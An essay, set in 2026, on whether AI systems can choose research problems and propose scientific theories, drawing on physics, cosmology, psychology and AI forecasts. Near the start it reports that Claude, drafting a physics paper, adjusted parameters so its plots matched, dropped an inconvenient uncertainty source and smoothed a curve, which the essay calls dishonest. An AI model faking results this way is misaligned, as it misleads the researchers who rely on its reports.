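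The problem concerned the debris that sprays out when electrons collide with their antiparticles. Physicists summarise its shape with a number, C, which is 0 for two narrow jets in opposite directions and 1 for an even spray. If only three particles come out they lie in a plane, and C can't exceed 0.75. The simplest calculation therefore stops abruptly at that value. Corrections to it contain terms that, apart from numerical factors, look like this:

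α × (ln |C − 0.75|)²

Here α measures the strength of the strong force and is about 0.12. When C is 0.001 away from 0.75, the term is about 5.7, which is far too large for a correction, and it grows without limit as C approaches 0.75. Physicists fix this by finding the pattern in these terms and adding them all up, which they call resummation.

Schwartz first asked each of the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude divide the work into 102 tasks, and after three days it had a professional-looking 20-page draft. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. When he asked for an uncertainty band, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

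The worst error was in the formula the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had taken it unchanged from a different physical system. It looked natural, and Schwartz needed hours to establish that it was wrong. He then told Claude which part to rederive from first principles, and Claude corrected it.

Claude also didn't know which checks to run, so Schwartz had to name the standard ones. Claude then did each in about five minutes, while a student might have needed two weeks. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months working alone, or one to two years with a student.

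Claude did every step of the calculation, while Schwartz decided what to work on, what to doubt and when to stop. This fits the argument that skill and judgement are separate. But some of what he supplied wasn't that kind of judgement. Somebody could write down a field's standard checks once for every later project, and altering a plot is dishonest, which is a different fault from poor taste. About half a year later, Opus 4.8 showed no significant cheating of this kind in the shadow evaluations, although its research choices were still poor.

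Schwartz calls LLMs "profoundly creative" but says they cannot tell which paths might be fruitful before trying them.

### What physicists say about taste

Physicists often call this ability taste. At a meeting of the American Physical Society, Schwartz said that taste, a sense for which problems are interesting, would be a key skill for scientists (APS News, 2026). According to Physics World, another speaker, Ginsberg, replied that so far only humans ask good questions. He argued that LLMs give the consensus answer, and that physicists are at their best when they depart from it. In the discussion afterwards, the speakers seemed to agree that people would contribute taste, creativity or good questions.

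Ginsberg's claim about consensus has held up poorly, since Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture that July. The claim about questions is harder to assess because it is unclear what makes a question good. If good questions are the ones people find interesting, people will have an advantage almost by definition. If they are the ones whose answers explain a lot, a machine could in principle learn to find them.

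Taste may also be hard to put into words. Georgescu (2026), in *The Invariants of Physics Research*, lists four lasting elements of a physicist's work: free play, deep craft, social interaction and the search for questions. She argues that these depend on experience, community and time in ways that are hard to formalise or automate. However, LLMs learned to write from examples, even though nobody had managed to write down rules for good prose.

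By the autumn of 2026, physicists disagreed about how long people would keep this advantage. Kagan-Kans (2026) interviewed Suvrat Raju, a co-creator of *TheoPhysEval*, for *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Raju does not plan a second version of the evaluation, because agents have nearly reached the limit of the well-defined calculations that people can do. He could keep asking them about open research, but he said that would not be an evaluation.

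A Chinese digest of the interviews, 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), gives several forecasts. Raju expects a period of at least a few months in which machines calculate and people think, and does not know what will follow. Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) points out that no machine can certify a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine gravity with quantum mechanics, because nobody knows the rules for judging one. Schwartz thinks this obstacle is temporary. He expects AI to do most of the creative steps by the summer of 2027 and to write papers from start to finish. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knows physicists who think their field is six to twelve months behind mathematics.

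Schwartz's forecast is based on little evidence. In his account of the Claude project, he wrote that models could do Harvard's physics coursework by August 2025 and a second-year student's project by December, and extrapolated to the level of a new PhD by March 2027. The two points are four months apart, and going from coursework to a supervised calculation may be much easier than going from a supervised calculation to choosing problems. Schwartz uses the models more than most physicists, so he is well placed to notice improvement, though he also gets free computing from Anthropic.

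Physicists who work with GPT-6 Astra still seem to choose the problems. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit describes a paper by a particle theorist who had apparently never written about lattice gauge theory, which replaces continuous spacetime with a grid of points. The theorist identified an important problem in that field, and Astra supplied long, rigorous proofs, much as a collaborating mathematician would.

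A badly chosen approach can waste such skill. On 25 November 2026 a Stanford physicist posted a paper on quantum gravity, parts of which he had worked out with Astra over several months. It doesn't come close to establishing such a theory, argues Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*. The paper uses canonical quantisation, which starts from a classical theory and turns its quantities into quantum operators. In classical physics, position times momentum is the same in either order. In quantum theory the order matters:

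xp − px = iħ

Here x is position, p is momentum, i is the square root of −1 and ħ is a constant of nature. One classical equation can therefore lead to several different quantum theories, and none is guaranteed to reproduce general relativity at large scales. Oppenheim says the original version of this programme stalled in the 1980s and that the new paper solves none of its big problems. He is not a neutral judge, because he has a rival theory in which gravity stays classical. If he is right, though, months of excellent calculation went into an unpromising approach. A person directed the work, so this would be as much evidence about human judgement as about Astra's. Oppenheim thinks AI will probably find a theory of quantum gravity eventually.

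### Whether machines can learn judgement

Physicists have to learn taste, and Schwartz says he acquired his through long experience. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks students learn the concepts behind routine problems by doing enough of them, and 虎嗅网 reports that he can't see how young people could skip this stage. If he is right, the claim that solving problems set by others doesn't teach judgement is too strong, at least for people.

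Machines may learn less from the same practice, because training usually rewards them for right answers, not for recognizing which problems are worth solving. To learn that, they would need to see how whole projects turn out. A physicist who starts three projects a year for thirty years sees how ninety turn out. A company could have agents run ninety small projects in a day, but the agents would learn from them only if there were a way to tell the successes from the failures.

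Machines learned something like taste in Go, where it is easy to collect many examples with known results. One of AlphaGo's neural networks estimated the chance of winning from the position on the board, a judgment that strong players had often described as a matter of intuition. The network learned from about 30 million positions, each labelled with the result of the game, but nobody has 30 million research projects with known results.

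The AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents never accepted a draft, and the team sees it as a possible substitute. Models may be better at recognising poor research than at avoiding it, and a reliable reviewer could provide the reward for reinforcement learning. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

### Fashion and merit

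Developers can also train models on what experts prefer, as Bao and colleagues did with their ranking model. But a model trained this way may learn to favor fashionable ideas over good ones.

Suppose experts give equal weight to two unrelated qualities of an idea, its merit and its fit with current fashion. A model that has learned their taste perfectly picks the idea they would like best out of 1,000. On average, the merit of that idea is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the idea with the most merit, so the model is useful. But its choice is also 2.3 standard deviations more fashionable than average, and a field that relied on such a model would become steadily more uniform.

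A model trained on the preferences of biologists in 1964 would probably have passed over Hamilton's papers, which most of them ignored. A model trained on Wolfgang Pauli's judgement would have advised against publishing Yang–Mills theory. Researchers could instead train a model on old proposals and the results of later experiments. Those results would be a better guide to merit, but there are few important theories to learn from, and scientists rarely publish the ideas they abandon. Citations are much easier to collect, but they also reflect fashion.

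### How well experts choose

Human experts are not very good at identifying the best work either. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. This was better than chance, but not by much, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%.

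Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with citations. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If this is true of research in general, discarding weak ideas is easier than recognising good ones, and machines may match people at it first.

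The best theorists may be much better at choosing their own line of research than at reviewing a stranger's paper in a few hours. This is hard to confirm because physicists credit people with taste after their choices have succeeded. If 1,000 physicists each bet on two ideas, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, about ten physicists will be right both times by luck alone.

### Trying everything

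If trials are easy enough to run, a system might need little judgement, because it could try every idea and keep the best. Schwartz was sceptical of this in his account of the Claude project. He thought the successes of automated science systems seemed somewhat forced, since their developers ran hundreds or thousands of trials and called the best one interesting. By October, however, he was running about 20 sessions at once, each with 10 to 20 agents and its own problem, and he was still choosing the problems.

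Whether this works depends more on the quality of the checking than on the resources each trial takes. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a check passes 95% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. About 50 bad ideas will pass along with the good one. A second independent check of the same quality leaves two or three bad ideas, and a third will usually remove those too. Several mediocre but independent checks could therefore replace much of the need for good judgement.

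Making the checks independent is difficult. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, and they caught many errors, but in a few cases all three models missed terms. Further checks by similar models would probably miss them too.

Calculations now take so little work that more papers are already appearing than physicists can read. 虎嗅网 reports that submissions in high-energy theory to arXiv rose by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026 from the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous twenty years was 8%. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but probably sound. If so, physicists need less help finding errors than deciding which results matter, and they have to decide that themselves when a machine cannot rank its own ideas.

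Karch says physicists have plenty of ideas about quantum gravity but lack experiments to test them. In fields like that, neither more trials nor better taste can show which theory is right.

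## Testing theories against the world

Mathematicians don't have Karch's problem, because a proof settles a question without any experiment. A theory of nature can pass every mathematical check and still be false. Some physicists therefore doubt that AI's success in mathematics is much evidence of how it will do in physics.

### What a proof leaves open

Marcela Carena, executive director of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, told Kenneth Chang of The New York Times that theories have to be tested against nature, because a theory can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about nature. Chang's November 2026 report also appeared in Portuguese in Estadão, as *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo*.

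General relativity is the example that Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, uses. Einstein's theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had known about that discrepancy for decades. Physicists also wanted a prediction of something nobody had measured. The theory supplied one, since it implies that starlight grazing the Sun bends by this angle:

bending = 4GM / (c²R)

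M is the Sun's mass and R is its radius. The angle comes to 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian estimate. Both values are mathematically possible, so astronomers had to photograph stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse to find out which was right.

Checking a derivation also doesn't test its starting assumptions. *A pesar de lo que digan Venkatesa Chandrasekaran y GPT-6 Astra* (@Wicho, 2026) reports that critics of the quantum gravity paper a Stanford physicist wrote with GPT-6 Astra mainly object that it rests on an assumption nobody has established. A proof checker could approve every line of such a paper without answering that objection.

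### Only one sky

Cosmologists face an unusually strict limit in testing theories because they can observe only one universe. They summarise the microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, by its power at each angular scale l, which measures how strongly the temperature varies between patches of sky about 180/l degrees across. A theory predicts the average power over all the skies that the same laws could have produced, and our sky is one random draw from them.

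At each scale the sky contains only 2l + 1 independent patterns from which to estimate that average. Sullivan, Hergt and Scott (2024), in *Methods for CMB map analysis*, give the resulting scatter, which cosmologists call cosmic variance. As a fraction of the power, it is:

uncertainty = √(2 / (2l + 1))

| l | Size of patches | Independent patterns | Uncertainty in the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 5 | 63% |
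| 10 | 18° | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 201 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.18° | 2,001 | 3% |

Estimating the power at l = 2 is like estimating how much height varies in a country by measuring five people. More precise measurements or a faster computer would not help much.

The measured power at l = 2 is only about a fifth of what the standard model of cosmology predicts. If the model is right, chance alone would produce a value that low in about one sky in twenty. The shortfall may not need an explanation, and no further analysis of the same five patterns can show whether it does. A theorist could still suggest that inflation lasted barely long enough, or that space is finite, and either idea might explain the shortfall.

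The limit is much less severe for a theory that changes the power at many scales at once. The scales from l = 2 to l = 30 together contain 957 patterns, which reduces the uncertainty in their overall strength to under 5%. Astronomers may also find new patterns to measure. Marc Kamionkowski and Abraham Loeb proposed a way in *Getting Around Cosmic Variance* (1997). Electrons in a distant cluster of galaxies scatter the microwave background, and the polarisation of the scattered light depends on how the sky looks from that cluster. Measuring many clusters would therefore sample parts of the early universe that we cannot see directly. The signal is roughly a thousandth as strong as the l = 2 pattern itself, so this would take much better instruments.

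### Two histories of dark energy

Even good measurements can leave rival theories standing. Estadão describes theorists as producing competing and often contradictory ideas that all fit the known results. Dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe speed up, is a current case. Cosmologists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and often let w change with time in a simple way:

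w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to its size today. If dark energy is constant, w₀ is −1 and wₐ is 0. In 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies with a telescope in Arizona, combined its data with the microwave background and a catalogue of exploding stars. It found a best fit near w₀ = −0.84 and wₐ = −0.62.

Those numbers imply that the density of dark energy rose until about four billion years ago, when it was 7% higher than now, and then began to fall. Ten billion years ago it would have been nearly 20% lower than now. Yet after cosmologists adjust the other quantities in each model, such as the share of matter, the two models predict distances to galaxies that differ by only about 1% or less.

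DESI's data favoured changing dark energy over constant dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the team used. Physicists usually require five to announce a discovery, and the changing version has two extra numbers to adjust. For now, either view is reasonable.

Better data may distinguish between these two versions without identifying the right theory. If dark energy changes, a new field or a modified law of gravity could produce the same curve. If it seems constant, it may only be changing too slowly to notice. With w at −0.99, its density would fall by just 2% while the universe doubled in size. Software can already generate thousands of candidate fields, as Sousa and colleagues' program did for inflation, so a shortage of candidates isn't holding cosmologists back.

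### Lost history and slow experiments

Evolutionary biologists have a similar difficulty, because they study events that happened once and left few traces, and behaviour rarely fossilises. According to Hamilton's rule, sterile workers should evolve more easily if their mother mates with only one male, because her offspring are then full siblings, on average as closely related to a worker as its own offspring would be. If the mother has many mates, most of the siblings are half-siblings, and a worker would have to raise about twice as many to make up for having no offspring.

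Nobody can observe the wasps and bees in which workers first appeared, so in 2008 William Hughes and colleagues inferred their mating habits from those of 267 living species. They found that females in all eight of the ancestral lineages they studied had probably mated with a single male. This is good but indirect evidence for kin selection. It came 44 years after Hamilton's 1964 papers, and it would have taken just as long if a machine had proposed the theory that year.

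Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* is a partial exception. In 1988 he started twelve populations from a single ancestor. Each day his team moves 1% of each population to fresh food, and the bacteria go through six to seven generations as they grow back. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the team freezes a sample that it can later revive to study an earlier stage of the populations' evolution.

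After about 31,500 generations, one population became able to live on citrate, a chemical in the growth medium that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. The bacteria might have needed one very rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or earlier mutations might have prepared the way. Zachary Blount and colleagues revived samples from different dates and let them evolve again. The ability reappeared only in populations started from generation 20,000 or later, which supports the second explanation.

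Few biologists can rerun evolution like this, and even this experiment could go only as fast as the bacteria reproduced. At its daily rate, 31,500 generations take 13 years, while in people they would take about 800,000 years. The argument also continued after the replay. In 2016 another group obtained bacteria that could use citrate within about 100 generations by selecting for them directly, and questioned how much the long history had mattered.

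### Whether the limit favours people

These limits apply to human theorists too. Farmer says that neither a theorist with a pencil nor a computer can settle a question about nature. Guth proposed inflation more than a decade before COBE found the fluctuations it needed, and the wait is not evidence about the quality of his proposal. If parity means proposing theories as good as those of experts, slow experiments handicap both AI and humans.

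Slow tests limit how much faster science could go. Suppose a theory takes one year to work out and nine years to test. A machine that does the theoretical work a hundred times faster shortens the whole project from ten years to just over nine. This is a reason to doubt that AI will bring a sudden flood of confirmed discoveries in cosmology, but it doesn't affect how well AI can propose theories.

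Chang's report goes further, saying that neither people nor the most advanced models can make significant advances in physics by thinking alone. This seems too strong if proposing a good theory counts as an advance. In 1911 Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. A German expedition set out to measure it in Crimea in 1914, but war broke out and the astronomers got no results. Einstein corrected the prediction by developing his theory further before anyone tested it. He relied on older observations and on the requirement that his equations be consistent, and a machine could use both.

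### Feedback for training

The limit may still matter for parity if machines need quick feedback to learn. In mathematics, developers can use a proof checker to reward a model during reinforcement learning. If training takes 100,000 graded attempts and each check takes ten seconds, a hundred computers would finish the checking in under three hours. Si and colleagues' volunteers needed 103 hours to try each research idea in language processing, so grading 100,000 ideas that way would take over 10 million hours, or about 5,000 years of full-time work for one person. Theories of the early universe could not be tested that many times on any budget.

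Human theorists learn from textbooks, failed calculations and criticism, with far fewer than 100,000 experimental tests. Many never see an experiment confirm one of their ideas, so learning to theorise can't in principle require rapid experiments. But people also learn from far fewer examples than current AI training methods use, so those methods may not work with so little feedback.

Developers have some substitutes. They can reward a theory for fitting existing data, but many bad theories would fit it too. They can use cutoff tests as training exercises, but history contains few important theories. They can also build simulated worlds with hidden laws, which provide unlimited practice, but a model might learn its developers' habits in building worlds instead of how to explain an unfamiliar one.

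Much therefore depends on whether models that learn from problems with quickly checked answers can apply that skill to problems without them. Astra's results on unpublished physics problems suggest that models can apply their training quite broadly. But those problems had definite answers, so the results give little evidence about how well the skill transfers to theories that nobody can yet check.

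### Robots and yeast

Some researchers have let machines run the experiments. In the 2000s, Ross King and colleagues in Britain built a laboratory robot called Adam to study baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must contain certain enzymes, because the reactions they catalyze took place, but did not know which genes produced the enzymes.

Adam had a logical model of yeast's metabolism and a database of genes from other organisms. It looked for yeast genes similar to those known to make the missing enzyme in other organisms. It then took yeast strains that lacked a suspected gene, grew them with selected nutrients, measured their growth and used the results to choose the next experiment. In 2009 the team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and that the experiments supported 12 of them.

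The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams replied that machines might contribute to what Kuhn called normal science, but they saw no way for one to bring about a scientific revolution. They were right about what Adam had done, since each of its hypotheses linked a gene to an enzyme within a framework that people had written, and it could not evaluate the framework itself.

### Theories of how people choose

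Psychologists can now automate more of the cycle, because they can recruit participants online and write many of their theories as short programs. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that does this with LLM agents. It studies how people choose between two products when several experts of differing reliability have rated each one.

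AutoCog starts with two theories. In each cycle, one agent designs an experiment for which the theories make different predictions, and the system collects choices from new participants. A second agent then works out why the weaker theory failed, and a third revises or replaces it. Over five cycles with 250 people, the prediction error of AutoCog's best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097.

Psychologists already had several accounts of such choices. People might count the experts in favour, follow the most reliable expert, or add up the ratings in proportion to reliability. AutoCog proposed that people give each expert this weight:

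weight = reliability^k

The exponent k differs from person to person. With k = 0 every expert counts equally, with k = 1 the weights match the reliabilities, and with a very large k only the best expert matters. One formula covers all three strategies, which is the kind of unification scientists want from a theory. The formula also predicted the choices in a much older study better than any of the three strategies did. Other researchers had arrived at a similar model using different AI methods, but Jagadish and colleagues say that work came out after the LLM's training data ended.

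In another run, experts could give a range of scores instead of 0 or 1. AutoCog proposed that each extra point counts for less as scores rise, so going from 0 to 1 matters more than going from 4 to 5. The researchers publicly registered this prediction and tested it on new participants. When two products had equal advantages at different ends of the scale, participants chose the one with the low-end advantage 58% of the time. In a further test, raising all the scores changed choices by only three percentage points, and the confidence interval just included zero.

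Jagadish and colleagues call the result a new and confirmed fact about how people decide. They acknowledge that it resembles prospect theory, a well-known account of choice in which people become less sensitive to gains and losses as these grow. Daniel Bernoulli used the same general idea in 1738 to explain attitudes to money, so AutoCog seems to have found a new application of a familiar principle.

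The same run did not rule out a rival theory, in which people treat a score as either good enough or not, depending on a threshold. Its average error was 0.0180, the same as the winner's. The researchers chose the winner after looking at plots of the predictions, and the follow-up study compared it with the three older strategies but not with this rival. If the threshold is 1, scores of 4 and 5 are both good enough and a score of 0 is not, so the threshold theory also predicts that people will prefer the low-end advantage. Two explanations can therefore fit the same choices, even in a field where another experiment takes little time.

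### More accurate and more complicated

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, Auto-Psych, and applies it to three classic problems: which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random, which object a speaker means by an ambiguous word, and how people guess a numerical category from a few examples. The system ran its own online experiments for the first two problems and used an existing set of 272,700 answers for the third.

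On all three, Auto-Psych found models that predicted people's answers better than the leading published ones. In a preregistered follow-up on ambiguous words with 1,108 participants, two of its three models significantly beat the best model it had started with. It could also recover strange rules that researchers had planted in simulated data, such as a rule that sequences with more heads seem more random. AutoCog passed similar tests, though it needed more cycles for some of the oddest rules. These results count against the view that LLMs can only reproduce theories from their training text.

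The gain in accuracy came with much more complicated models. Auto-Psych's best model of randomness had 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each person, while the most complex published model had seven in all. The researchers removed one mechanism at a time to see which ones improved the predictions. Several made no difference, but much of the complexity helped. Prystawski and colleagues accept that such models may still not give psychologists a satisfying explanation.

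Neither team asked human theorists to work from the same data for the same length of time, so the results do not show that the systems propose theories as well as experts do. Published models are a demanding standard because experts spent years on them. But nobody had tuned the structure of those models to these experiments, whereas both systems revised their theories after seeing the results. People also chose the topics, the form of the experiments and the systems' starting theories.

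Neither team retrained its LLMs on the experimental results, so the theories improved while the models stayed the same. Developers could in principle use such experiments as a reward for training, but at AutoCog's 25 participants per experiment, grading 100,000 theories would require 2.5 million people. Jagadish and colleagues suggest running early searches on a model that imitates human answers and saving real participants for the best candidates. This works only to the extent that the model imitates people accurately, and it is likely to be least accurate where a new theory would be most useful.

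Other sciences could use parts of this approach. A robot could tend thousands of bacterial populations and choose the most informative samples to revive, though 500 generations would still take 75 days in Lenski's conditions. An agent could work out which observations would best distinguish a constant dark energy from a changing one, but astronomers would then need years to make those observations.

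## Expert surveys and dated forecasts

Since the 1950s, experts have been predicting when machines will make discoveries. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to give some idea of how reliable such forecasts are.

### A theorem within ten years

In a November 1957 speech, written with Allen Newell and published in 1958, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, write music that critics admired, and "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, as AutoCog's theories now do.

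None of this had happened by the end of 1967. The date of the theorem depends on what counts. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, but they had devised the proof themselves. The best candidate is from 1996, when William McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about the rules of logic that had been open since the 1930s. The program found the proof without help, though people had stated the conjecture and it mattered mainly to specialists. The prediction therefore took 39 years to come true if the Robbins proof counts, or 69 years, until 2026, if the problem has to be famous.

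Newell and Simon had some reason for optimism, because their Logic Theorist could prove simple theorems by chaining axioms together. But its searches soon became far too slow, as Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* explains. Newell and Simon had extrapolated from easy cases to hard ones, and anyone who extrapolates from Astra's physics calculations to theories of the early universe risks the same error. A sceptic who concluded in 1968 that machines would never prove an important theorem would have made a worse mistake. Fortune (1958) said only that a computer might "someday" do it, which was correct but gave no date.

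### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked when a well-funded laboratory could build AI to do each of 39 tasks. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. Three of the tasks bear on discovery:

- "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and think up the theorems too.
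- Take a list of long-unsolved problems in mathematics and "solve one without more input from humans".
- Explore a virtual world, then "output the differential equations governing that world in symbolic form".

The researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. They expected the other six to take longer: these three, writing a machine-learning paper, replicating one and wiring a house. They put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 10% chance of it happening by 2027. They expected the unsolved problem to take longer still, which is consistent with that forecast because people hadn't solved those problems either.

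The wording of the questions had a large effect on the answers. Half of the respondents named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Answers that shift by decades with the wording give only a rough idea of what researchers believe.

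None of the 39 tasks was to propose a theory of nature. The closest, about a virtual world, was to find laws rather than a theory, which is also what BACON was designed to do.

### Panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute surveyed 277 experts, 58 "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier contests, and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

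The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, the middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 81%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts, so expertise seems to have made little difference.

The panel's eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026) asked about artificial general intelligence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as an affordable system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Even a system that met this definition might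 not propose theories well, because doing so could fall within the 10% of a physicist's tasks that the system need not do well.

Questions about what panellists will agree on can mislead. In an earlier question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that the expected share of votes is not the probability of the scenario. Someone who thinks a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens could answer 25% and still consider rapid progress impossible. The institute later corrected its wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

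Anyone can make predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus, but some of its science questions attract few people. By June 2026, 70 forecasters had answered *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022). Their median was June 2039, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from November 2029 to 2081. By January 2025, only 14 had answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which is about a Millennium problem and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median was December 2033, and the middle half ran from before 2030 to June 2046.

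### Nobel prizes as a target

In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who now runs Sony AI, challenged researchers to build an AI system that can make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* describes this Nobel Turing Challenge, which has a target date of 2050. The AI must run the whole project, from hypothesis to data analysis, according to Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025).

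Two Nobel laureates expressed doubts in Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* Stefan Hell said someone would still have to recognise when the AI was right and confirm the finding in a laboratory. Walter Gilbert worried that researchers guided by LLMs would all end up asking the same questions.

A Nobel Prize is a poor test of theory generation. Neither cosmic inflation nor kin selection has won one. AlphaFold led to one, but it is a tool rather than a theory, and the prize went to people. Metaculus had sensibly asked about its creators, not the program, in *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize*.

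### Forecasts from AI companies

Company leaders expect much faster progress than the panel does. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the LEAP results, says these leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half.

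These people know about unreleased models, but their companies also raise money and recruit staff by promising rapid progress. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP, said Hassabis's statement influenced his Millennium forecast more than anything else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he describes having to decide whether Hassabis was a serious person. The president of the Clay institute, who was not selling an AI model, said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

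### Forecasts that have come due

The table compares several recent forecasts with events up to December 2026. It includes the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), which 230 people had answered.

| Forecast | Made | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, on a long-unsolved maths problem | October 2023 | Even odds only after 2047 | An OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |
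| Hassabis, on a Millennium problem | January 2025 | By about July 2026 | OpenAI got there two months later |
| Metaculus, on AI solving the next Millennium problem | By November 2025 | 38% chance | It did so ten months later |
| OpenAI, on AI discoveries in 2026 | November 2025 | "Very small" ones | Its model solved Navier–Stokes |
| LEAP experts, on the longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

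Almost all of these forecasts were too cautious, including OpenAI's own. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a rival solved the problem. The researchers' task also ruled out further human input, so the Navier–Stokes solution arguably does not quite meet it. Still, a forecast that put a 50% chance more than twenty years away looks badly wrong.

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as those who expected it much later. A good one-year record is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range dates to trust.

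No comparable forecast about a scientific theory has come due. In August 2026, *Quo Vadis?* (2026) concluded that AI had made no discovery comparable to the most transformative in the history of science, and mentioned repeated failures to predict the pace of AI. The forecast dates for mathematics were too late, but the reasons that LEAP collected only partly support moving every date for machine theorists earlier. Many of the doubters had said that a Millennium problem would need deep new concepts beyond the reach of current AI. They would probably say the same about a theory, though their argument is now weaker. Many of the optimists, however, had pointed out that a computer can check mathematics, an advantage that does not extend to cosmology.

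### Why agreed events can still leave a dispute

LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A Navier–Stokes solution announced in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so under LEAP's rules the answer for 2027 will be no.

Forecasters often use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Mayland noticed the waiting period and gave 2% for 2027, which will score 0.0004. Someone who correctly predicted a solution in 2026 but answered 90% without reading the rules will score 0.81.

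The phrase "substantially assist" is vaguer. It applies if five specialists would agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably could not have been made without AI. OpenAI's method drew a good deal on the work of Spanish mathematicians, so a panel could reasonably disagree about how much AI added.

AI's theories will cause more disputes than its proofs. In June 2025 RAND predicted several years in which some experts would call AI's ideas groundbreaking and others would call them obvious. Anyone can produce a correct new result by chaining known facts together, and what researchers consider important depends partly on fashion. RAND also expected that scientists would develop ideas in long exchanges with LLMs, and that nobody could then say who deserved the credit. Much as RAND predicted, both sides in the disputes over the phage tails and Claude's DNA repeats agree on most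 of what happened but disagree about how much the AI contributed.

### A question two opponents could accept

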